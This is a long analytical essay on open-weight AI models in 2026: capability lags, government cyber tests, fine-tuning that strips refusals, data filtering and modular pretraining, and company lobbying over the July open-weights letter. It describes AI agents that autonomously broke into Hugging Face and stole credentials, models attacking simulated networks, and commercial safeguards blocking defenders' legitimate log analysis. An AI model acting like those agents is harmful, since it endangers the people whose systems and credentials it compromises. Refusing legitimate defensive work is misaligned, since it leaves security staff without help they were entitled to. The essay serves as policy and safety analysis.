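Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models in general ability between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag was the number of days since that date. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher at least 5 per cent of the time. The average lag was four months, or six months when the open-weight model had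 to have the higher score outright.

Both figures may be too low, because closed developers keep some models private and developers of open models seem to tune theirs more aggressively for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. It scored 91 per cent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but 42 to Opus's 61 on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another. The gap may be wider on the private test partly because the science questions have become too easy to separate strong models.

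Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks and with simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. An attack on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with either of the closed models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

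| What the lag measures | Source and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, average for January to May | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | AISI, July 2026 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | AISI, July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking benchmarks combined, GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

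Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the October figure for hacking doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. The choice of test can even make the gap disappear. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known weaknesses, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, where a model has to build a working attack.

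AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix their systems with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In April 2026 it recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability so far, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would have reached the same level between August and November. AISI cautions that it can't predict from its measurements whether open models will repeat those jumps.

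### What governments found in Chinese models

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested its hacking ability between those dates. One exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, simulated an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

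Average scores don't show what a persistent attacker could do. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be harder to attack. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 gained full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Moonshot AI has since published a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so these results probably understate the capabilities of models people can now download.

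The safeguards on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese models, had large gaps. GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty openly malicious requests CAISI sent it, but it never refused to build working attacks on real software when CAISI didn't state a malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work either. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed answer full of mistakes would count the same as a useful one.

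Better refusals would stop little beyond casual misuse, because anyone who runs a model privately can remove them. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Determined attackers pose much the same risk whether they use an American open model that refuses harmful requests or an equally capable Chinese one that complies.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

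Tests of a model as released, with its refusals intact, are a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the weights. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers altered the larger version as an attacker might. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions they had to answer. The first was whether attackers could train the model to reach the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

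In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained an open-weight model to stop refusing requests, which barely affected its other abilities, and then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

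Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking training made little difference. The model remained behind o3 and, like every other model in the comparison, couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them.

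OpenAI concluded that neither danger was large enough to prevent release. It was judging its own product, but the comparison with other open models was biased against its model, because its researchers didn't give the others the same dangerous training. A more serious limitation is that most of the biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for the steps of making a weapon, and nobody tested whether a person with the model could make one.

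The reassuring result is also dated. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss scores 141 and o3 scores 147, but Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. The index doesn't measure biology, so it can't show that newer open models have reached the High level, but the scores mean that nobody can assume they are weaker than o3. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued.

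### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Since users can train refusals away, some researchers try to stop the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed selected subjects from the training data of open-weight models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the missing abilities were hard to restore, although an attacker with enough data and computing power could recover some of them.

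A model filtered to exclude virology is no use to someone developing a vaccine, and training a separate frontier model for each group of users is too expensive. Roland and colleagues, from AE Studio and Anthropic, designed a way to get several versions from one training run. They add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment, training on a virology passage always updated the virology module but updated the rest of the network only half the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collected in the module. Before publishing the weights, a developer could delete that module and keep the complete model for approved laboratories.

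They measured what remained with a "compute ratio":

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to match the result ÷ training the ordinary model received in full

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good at a subject as an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 means it is as good as the ordinary model was 60 per cent of the way through training. In a trial on children's stories, the modular model averaged 0.95 on story topics it was meant to keep. It scored 0.61 on a topic it was meant to lose, against 0.65 for a model that had never seen stories on that topic. Both scores are well above zero because much of what helps a model predict a story, such as grammar, is common to every topic.

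The main experiment covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, using a model with 800 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The modular model performed about as well as five separately filtered models that together took five times as much computation to train. When half the training data had no labels, it did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on the subjects it was meant to lose, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). This matters because nobody can label the whole internet accurately. In larger models, up to 5 billion parameters, the score on the removed subjects fell further.

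Even so, 5 billion parameters is small. At two bytes each, they would fill about 10 gigabytes, less than 1 per cent of the size of Kimi K3. The simulated attack was also small. It used about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training on each missing subject, far less than OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could use. Roland and colleagues also don't know what happens to the separation when a developer finishes training the model as an assistant.

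Leaving hazardous material out of training data will probably work better for biology than for hacking. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. A developer can't remove the skills that overcome those weaknesses without ruining the model for ordinary programming. Dangerous biology depends more on specialised knowledge, but a developer has to remove that knowledge thoroughly. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI hadn't halved.

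### The Hugging Face break-in

Defenders of open release often mention an attack on the hosting company Hugging Face. In July 2026 a group of AI agents, acting without step-by-step human direction, uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The agents stole passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff responding to the incident analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The analysis and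 the stolen credentials in the log stayed on Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the attack and didn't know at the time which model had carried it out. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that it was two of its own closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

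This is good evidence for the narrow claim that a capable model on a defender's own machines can be valuable when outside services refuse to help or the data is too sensitive to send. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face also used the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to detect the attack. According to Hugging Face, its monitoring system had already raised the alarm before it used GLM-5.2 for the analysis.

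This account is much weaker evidence that open release helps defenders overall, because it covers one incident and comes from a company whose business depends on open models. Closed developers could have solved the same problem by giving verified security teams a less restricted version, though the teams would still have had to send the developers the log. Because the attackers didn't use open weights, the incident can't show how much open weights help attackers. It does count against the idea that keeping weights private is enough to keep a model under control.

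Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital needs longer. Both can be right, since a fix protects everyone who installs it and attackers look for those who haven't. The Firefox test supports Papadatos because the attacks worked before users could install a fix.

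Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would have better tools than attackers when they estimated that the risk of hacking was low. Publishing the best models immediately would remove that advantage, while keeping them closed permanently would leave people in Hugging Face's position without help. Delaying publication might serve defenders better than either. Z.ai tried something like this in August 2026, when it initially gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. By October, Epoch AI listed it as an open-weight model.

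### Why biology may be different

In its reply to the July letter, Anthropic argued that broad access might favour attackers in biology. It reasoned that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US government's crash programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Anthropic presented this as a worry and asked for tests to settle it.

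Recent experience supports the point about slow defence, but there is less evidence about attackers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. However, making a weapon takes more than advice. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information they would need for a biological attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle. Those studies tested much weaker models than today's, so they offer little reassurance now.

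| Claim | Evidence so far | What would test it further |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't recall open models or protect their safeguards | Strong, and both sides largely accept it | Safeguards that survive a well-funded attacker |
| Outsiders can examine open models for themselves | Strong: governments do it | Whether users install the repairs |
| Open models help people hack | Working attacks in tests, and a reported attack on Taiwan | Counts of real attacks by the kind of model used |
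| Open models help defenders more than attackers | A few cases, including Hugging Face | Comparing many incidents with and without a private model |
| Having many models prevents widespread failures | Mostly analogy | Checking whether different models fail on the same tasks |
| Leaving out dangerous material makes open release safe | Promising results in small models | A frontier-sized model and a million-dollar attack |
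| Open models enable novices to make biological weapons | Mostly written tests | Laboratory trials with harmless organisms |

Results on hacking can't stand in for the biology results missing from the bottom of the table. Researchers can run a hacking attack to see whether it works, but biology tests have to stop well short of a weapon, so researchers infer the danger from written answers or harmless laboratory work. AISI also warns against applying its measured lag to other abilities. The lag in biological knowledge could be much shorter. GLM-5.2 came within two points of Mythos Preview on CAISI's science questions, some of which concern biology, but scored 21 to Mythos's 57 on ExploitBench.

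Biological misuse is in some ways easier to prevent than hacking. A hacker may need only a computer, but someone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can control some of those. Leaving material out of a model's training data also looks most promising in biology.

The two risks also differ in how safely the world can learn from mistakes. Özcan and colleagues argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't prove open models are safe, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be dangerous. With hacking, defenders can learn from a series of limited attacks what to repair before something worse happens. A pandemic might come without any such warning, and developers couldn't take back the model that had helped cause it.

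## What companies said, set against how they earn money

Tests have not settled the most serious questions, so lawmakers have had to rely partly on what companies tell them. Companies have given them conflicting advice since at least 2023.

### The argument over licences in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models and take the licence away from developers that broke safety rules. At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted rules for risky uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

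Stigler thought an established industry would ask for licensing, and OpenAI was then the market leader. But Altman also asked the senators to spare small companies and open-source projects. A few days later he and two colleagues wrote on OpenAI's website that projects below a high capability threshold should face no licences or audits.

That autumn, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI start-ups, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, and were spreading fear of human extinction to win laws against it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on social media of attempting regulatory capture. He warned that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI.

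Hassabis rejected the accusation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which is hard to reconcile with a plot by big technology companies. His example shows that some of the fear was sincere, but not that Altman's was. LeCun and Ng also had interests at stake. Meta was publishing its Llama models, and start-ups like the ones Ng backed could build on them for free.

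Three years later the men LeCun had named were no longer on the same side. Hassabis endorsed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, Altman's company signed it, and Amodei's did not. Altman had also dropped the idea of licences. In June 2026 he went to Washington to argue against requiring government approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Instead, he asked Congress to increase funding for the Commerce Department's testing programme.

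Self-interest doesn't neatly explain this change. Cheap open models threatened OpenAI's income far more in 2026 than in 2023, so a licensing requirement that kept them out should have appealed to OpenAI more, unless the company feared that officials would delay its own models too.

### What the July letter argues

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, and soon afterwards reporters learned that the Trump administration had revived a plan to ban Chinese models. Four days after those reports, 25 companies and organisations published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The three-page letter doesn't directly mention China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out.

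Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories recall the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose work now supports most of the internet, and argue that open weights could do the same for AI. A hospital or a small manufacturer could build on a good model without training one, use cheap, specialised models for routine work, and pay for a frontier model only when it needed one. Customers wouldn't get stuck with one supplier, and companies would compete harder in chips, cloud computing and applications as well as in models. This vision leaves plenty of room for sellers of closed frontier models, which may have made it easier for some of them to sign.

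On safety, the signatories say that attackers can breach or misuse closed models too, and that these models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They expect outside scrutiny to make models safer, as it did with open-source software. The comparison with software is weaker for safety than for economics, because a programmer can read source code to find and fix a faulty line, but researchers can interpret only a little of what a large model's weights do.

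The argument that defenders need models as strong as the attackers' is also incomplete. It supports giving defenders such models, but to justify giving them to everyone, the signatories would have to show that publication helps defenders more than it helps attackers, and they don't try to.

They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but the only threat they discuss in any detail is hacking. They never mention biological weapons. This matters because they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and the first demonstrated harm from a biological weapon could be a pandemic.

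The letter asks the US government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, to consider how applications can spread the use of AI, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Some of the benefit would go directly to signatories. Public money for computing power would buy chips from companies such as Nvidia and AMD, or time on machines owned by Microsoft and Amazon.

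The signatories don't say when a restriction would stop being premature, or how capable a model would have to be to justify one. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* calls the text vague enough to read in several ways. Companies that want no rules could sign it alongside companies that want mandatory tests next year.

The letter's last subject is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The signatories call this a normal way to improve and check models. They want lawmakers to distinguish it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", for which they favour narrow legal and commercial remedies. TechRadar reported that Moonshot AI was accused at the time of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, and that the company denied it.

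### From 25 names to more than 270

OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic were missing from the first list. OpenAI joined almost immediately, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), datelined 24 July, counts it among 32 signatories. Google signed that weekend. Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026) counted 50 names on 27 July and noted that Amazon was still absent. Amazon had signed by 2 August, according to Willison. On 3 August, Microsoft put the total at more than 270, and it later stopped adding names.

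The table sorts all of the first 25, and some of those who came later, by what brings in most of their money.

| Main source of revenue | First 25 signatories | Some later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and computers | Nvidia, Dell | AMD, Intel, Cisco |
| Cloud computing, hosting and networks | Microsoft, Hugging Face, Telnyx | Cloudflare, CoreWeave, Together AI |
| Software and applications | Arena, Box, CrowdStrike, IBM, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow | SAP, Atlassian, Zoom |
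| AI models, at least partly open | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Reflection | Cohere, Liquid AI |
| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | General Catalyst, ARK Invest |
| Non-profits and trade groups | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla | EleutherAI, Open Compute Project Foundation |
| Advertising, retail and other industries | Meta, Mariana Minerals | Google, Amazon, SpaceX, Uber |
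| Access to closed frontier models | None | OpenAI |

None of the 25 first signatories gets most of its income from selling access to closed frontier models. Tom's Hardware said that none of them sells such access, which is a little too strong, because Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers.

On its own, the empty cell is weak evidence for the economic theory. Suppose 500 companies might plausibly have signed and five of them were closed frontier developers. A random draw of 25 companies would have had a 77 per cent chance of including none of the five. The absences are stronger evidence than this only because nobody draws up such a list at random, and anyone trying to impress Washington would have wanted OpenAI and Google near the top.

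The prediction about chip makers and cloud firms is more accurate. Nvidia, AMD and Intel all signed, as did every company except Oracle among the five that, according to Epoch AI, hold most of the world's AI computing power. What they sell probably explains part of their support. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* concludes that the industry is dividing along economic lines, with infrastructure companies supporting open weights and frontier developers more sceptical.

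Application companies fit the theory too. Replit sells tools for making software with AI. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that the industry would welcome it. In early tests, Replit had found Kimi K3 "pretty exceptional" at design.

Many of these companies keep their own main products closed. Palantir and ServiceNow sell proprietary software, Google does not publish its leading Gemini models, and Meta's newest model when it signed in July, Muse Spark, was also closed. This doesn't strictly contradict the letter, which asks lawmakers to leave open models alone but doesn't ask anyone to publish one. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how much openness these companies would accept in their own business.

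Among security companies, CrowdStrike signed on the first day, and Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler followed. Their staff see real attacks every day, so their support for the claim that open models help defenders deserves some weight. But these companies also sell security products, and demand for those is unlikely to fall if attackers get better tools.

### The signatories that are hardest to explain

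OpenAI is the only signatory in the table that makes most of its money from closed frontier models. Shortly before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI had also warned against distillation. It then signed the letter, which defends open weights and calls distillation a widely used technique.

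OpenAI's public remarks leave room for both positions. Its spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness", but wanted a national framework for evaluating new models, without explaining how it would work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters the day before the letter that "having more models is a good thing". According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Altman was trying to take both sides. His company backed investment in open AI, and he said its researchers had helped shape a petition for tools to slow AI development.

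Forlini suggests that OpenAI mainly feared the government deciding which models companies may offer. OpenAI had recently had to work "very closely with the government" before launching GPT-5.6 Sol. It may also have signed partly out of embarrassment, because The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* had named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the non-signatories that would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI also gave up very little by signing, because the letter is compatible with the framework it wants.

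Revenue alone does not explain why OpenAI signed and Anthropic refused. It is plausible that OpenAI feared officials and Anthropic feared cheap competitors, but both companies sell the same kind of product and face both threats. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes Anthropic as left alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google still depend on, so something else must explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI and Google have open models of their own to defend, while Anthropic does not. Hassabis mentioned that people had downloaded Google's Gemma models more than 300 million times.

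Amazon's main revenue comes from retail, which has almost no bearing on its stake in this dispute. It rents out computing power, which gives it a reason to like open models, but it also owns a share of Anthropic. *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon valued that share at $190.4 billion in June. The theory predicts that a cloud firm with such a holding will be cautious, and Amazon did sign the letter later than its competitors. Microsoft doesn't fit the pattern, because it organised the letter despite having a large stake in OpenAI and selling computing power to Anthropic.

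Nvidia has been careful not to attack closed models, as one would expect of a company that sells chips to their developers. On 27 July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with SpaceXAI, the start-up Thinking Machines and more than 25 other companies. The alliance calls for open research and wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". In the announcement, Nvidia conceded that people can weaken an open model's safeguards or use it for cyberattacks, but argued that these risks are "not unique to open systems". It added that the world needs both open and closed models, as it had argued earlier in Briski's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*.

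That same week, Nvidia invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, a secretive company led by OpenAI's former chief scientist. Forlini thinks the deal is a way to keep a long-term customer. She also expects open models to matter more to Nvidia as OpenAI and Anthropic design their own chips. If she is right, outsiders should be able to see Nvidia's support for open models grow as those two companies buy less from it.

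### How much a signature is worth

Signing committed these companies to almost nothing, since they didn't promise to publish a model, spend money or turn down a contract. The first 25 names are somewhat better evidence of conviction than the rest, because by the following Monday companies risked criticism for not signing. Anthropic's absence had made the news, and some people accused it of wanting to ban its competitors. A company that signed on 30 July may have cared deeply about open weights or may simply have wanted to avoid similar criticism.

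Outsiders also don't know which companies Microsoft and Nvidia approached or which ones refused, so a missing name can mean that a company was opposed, was indifferent or didn't reply.

What companies tell officials in private could be more revealing, but the public learns of it mostly through reporters, whose sources have their own interests. An official who wants to ban Chinese models gains from a story that the leading American developers are worried about them, and a rival of OpenAI gains from a story that OpenAI contradicts its public position in private. Draft amendments and records of meetings would be much better evidence than letters or leaks. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public in the summer of 2026, so they had investors to think about whenever they spoke.

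### What Anthropic wants

In an essay on 10 June 2026, before the letter appeared, Amodei argued that frontier models, like cars, aircraft and drugs, should have to pass rigorous tests. Independent testers would look for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons. If a model presented unacceptable risks, he wrote, the government should be able to "block or deter deployment", as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) called this far more aggressive than most proposals.

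Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". Only a closed developer could obey an order to reverse a release, so a regulator with this power could allow a closed model's release provisionally but would have to be sure that an open model met the standards before its release.

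Later that month, the White House raised a security flaw, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the government used export controls to force the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that the company then made the same case against Washington that it later declined to sign. There is some tension between these positions, though a company can support a power to block models on the basis of independent tests and still object to how officials used a different power. Amodei repeated his call for mandatory tests afterwards, even though a company that supported regulation only to hinder its rivals had good reason to go quiet by July.

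Anthropic published Amodei's reply to the letter on 27 July. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He argued that such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, so it makes no difference which models American businesses download. He also fears that someone will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model itself will be seriously misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. He wrote that open weights may increase these risks, but that a ban would stop only legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers.

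Amodei proposed three other measures. The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should deter industrial-scale distillation. And all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed and wherever they come from, should have to pass tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. He thought China might agree to some of this, since it has no interest in helping terrorists make biological weapons either.

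| Question | The July letter | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Should governments ban open weights? | No | No |
| Do open weights widen access and give customers control? | Yes | Yes |
| Do they strengthen competition? | Yes | Yes, at least for some uses |
| How should the law treat distillation? | Narrow remedies for unlawful copying | The same, with action against industrial-scale operations |
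| Do they make AI safer? | They may be one of the most important ways to do so | The opposite is at least as likely |
| Should powerful models have to pass tests before release? | No position | Yes |
| Should the US restrict chip sales to China? | No position | Yes |

The two texts are closer than the quarrel over them suggests. Amodei made the gap look wider by objecting to the claim that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories wrote only that openness "may" be one of the most important paths to safety. The main practical disagreement is whether developers should have to test powerful models before publishing them, a question the signatories avoided.

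Anthropic gives up less commercially by rejecting a ban than it might seem, because the two measures it does support would also weaken its cheap competitors. According to Amodei, distillation lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier, and they need American chips to do better. If Washington stopped the distillation and cut off the chips, the strongest open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, would fall further behind Claude. But both measures also follow directly from Amodei's fear of authoritarian governments, so his support for them doesn't show whether that fear or commercial interest is the stronger motive.

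### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI and a venture capitalist, has been the most prominent person to accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. He says the rules its leaders justify on safety grounds would entrench the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models. When Anthropic did not sign the July letter, he and others said it was using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

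*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford independent testing, and that restrictions on open models would hurt smaller firms that can't pay for billion-dollar training runs. It also notes that Amodei once told the Senate that open-source models were "going down a very dangerous path", and quotes the French commentator Arnaud Bertrand, who summarised Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition".

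Both sides can cite that Senate testimony. Amodei gave it in July 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic and no open model came close to either, so he was warning about open weights before Anthropic took the lead or lost customers to Kimi. But Anthropic has always sold closed models, so its stated beliefs have matched its commercial interests throughout.

Anthropic answers the charge by saying that a ban would protect American AI companies without reducing the risks Anthropic worries about most. This addresses Bertrand's version, because Anthropic publicly argued against a ban in July 2026, when a company that wanted Washington to ban its competition had an ideal opportunity to push for one. Sacks's version is unaffected, because a company can oppose a ban and still profit from milder rules.

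Mandatory tests would apply to closed developers as well, and Anthropic has backed tests that would raise its own costs. In Massachusetts, it endorsed a version of a safety bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue developers that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Still, as Salop and Scheffman showed, a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more.

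The claim that small firms couldn't afford the tests is weaker than it looks, at least against the July proposal, because Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Governments can also do the testing themselves, as CAISI did when it downloaded GLM-5.2. That leaves large developers of open models, such as Moonshot AI and Meta, which could pay for tests but whose models might not pass. If testers judged each model as its users receive it, a closed model could pass with the help of safeguards and monitoring, while an equally capable open model would have to be safe even after someone had trained away its refusals. This is a fair test if the aim is to prevent misuse, but it would also benefit Anthropic, whose models are closed.

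Much would then depend on where the government set the threshold for testing. If the threshold were fixed, the best open models would cross it only months after the closed ones, and some might never be publishable. If the government raised it as the frontier advanced and defenders caught up, the tests would mostly delay Anthropic and its closed competitors, while open models a few months behind would be exempt. A company that cared only about profit would have little reason to ask for that. Amodei has said that only "sufficiently capable" models should face the tests, without giving a number.

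## What companies did: prices, markets and changes of release policy

Companies' release decisions are better evidence of what they want than their signatures on the July letter. They gave up almost nothing by signing, but publishing a strong model can cost a company much of its income.

### What a closed model is worth

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models through one account. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the prices of 152 models there. Open models cost about 87 per cent less than closed ones with the same score on a common index of ability, after allowing for the model's age, its developer and a few technical features. The gap was about 90 per cent in a 2026 version of the paper.

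Competition among hosts explains much of the price gap between open and closed models. Any firm with enough chips can download an open model and rent out access to it, and in late 2025 at least ten firms were doing so for each of 14 open models. Most closed models had a single seller. Competition pushes an open model's price down towards the cost of computing, while a closed developer also has to recover what it spent on training. The gap is therefore not all profit, but a closed developer would lose most of this premium if customers came to see open and closed models as interchangeable.

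In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025 and took more than 95 per cent of the revenue, at about six times the price of open ones. Many customers chose a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching in those cases would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market that year. They suggest that customers didn't switch because of habit, trust in familiar brands, the cost of switching and wariness of foreign models.

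The $24.8 billion is probably too high. Nagle and Yue scaled it up from a marketplace with under 1 per cent of the market, and they relied on public benchmarks, which tend to flatter open models. Some of those customers may simply have noticed that the closed model worked better. (Nagle also has a post at the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter, and three of the four people behind the Demirer paper work for Microsoft or Amazon.)

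By June 2026 corporate customers were complaining about their AI bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a consultant who said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. It also quotes Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calling the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating".

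### What makes customers switch

Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, as more capable open models appeared. By December it had fallen back to 25 per cent, a drop Demirer and colleagues attribute to popular closed models from xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1. The investor Tunguz put the share at 69 per cent in a 2026 snapshot.

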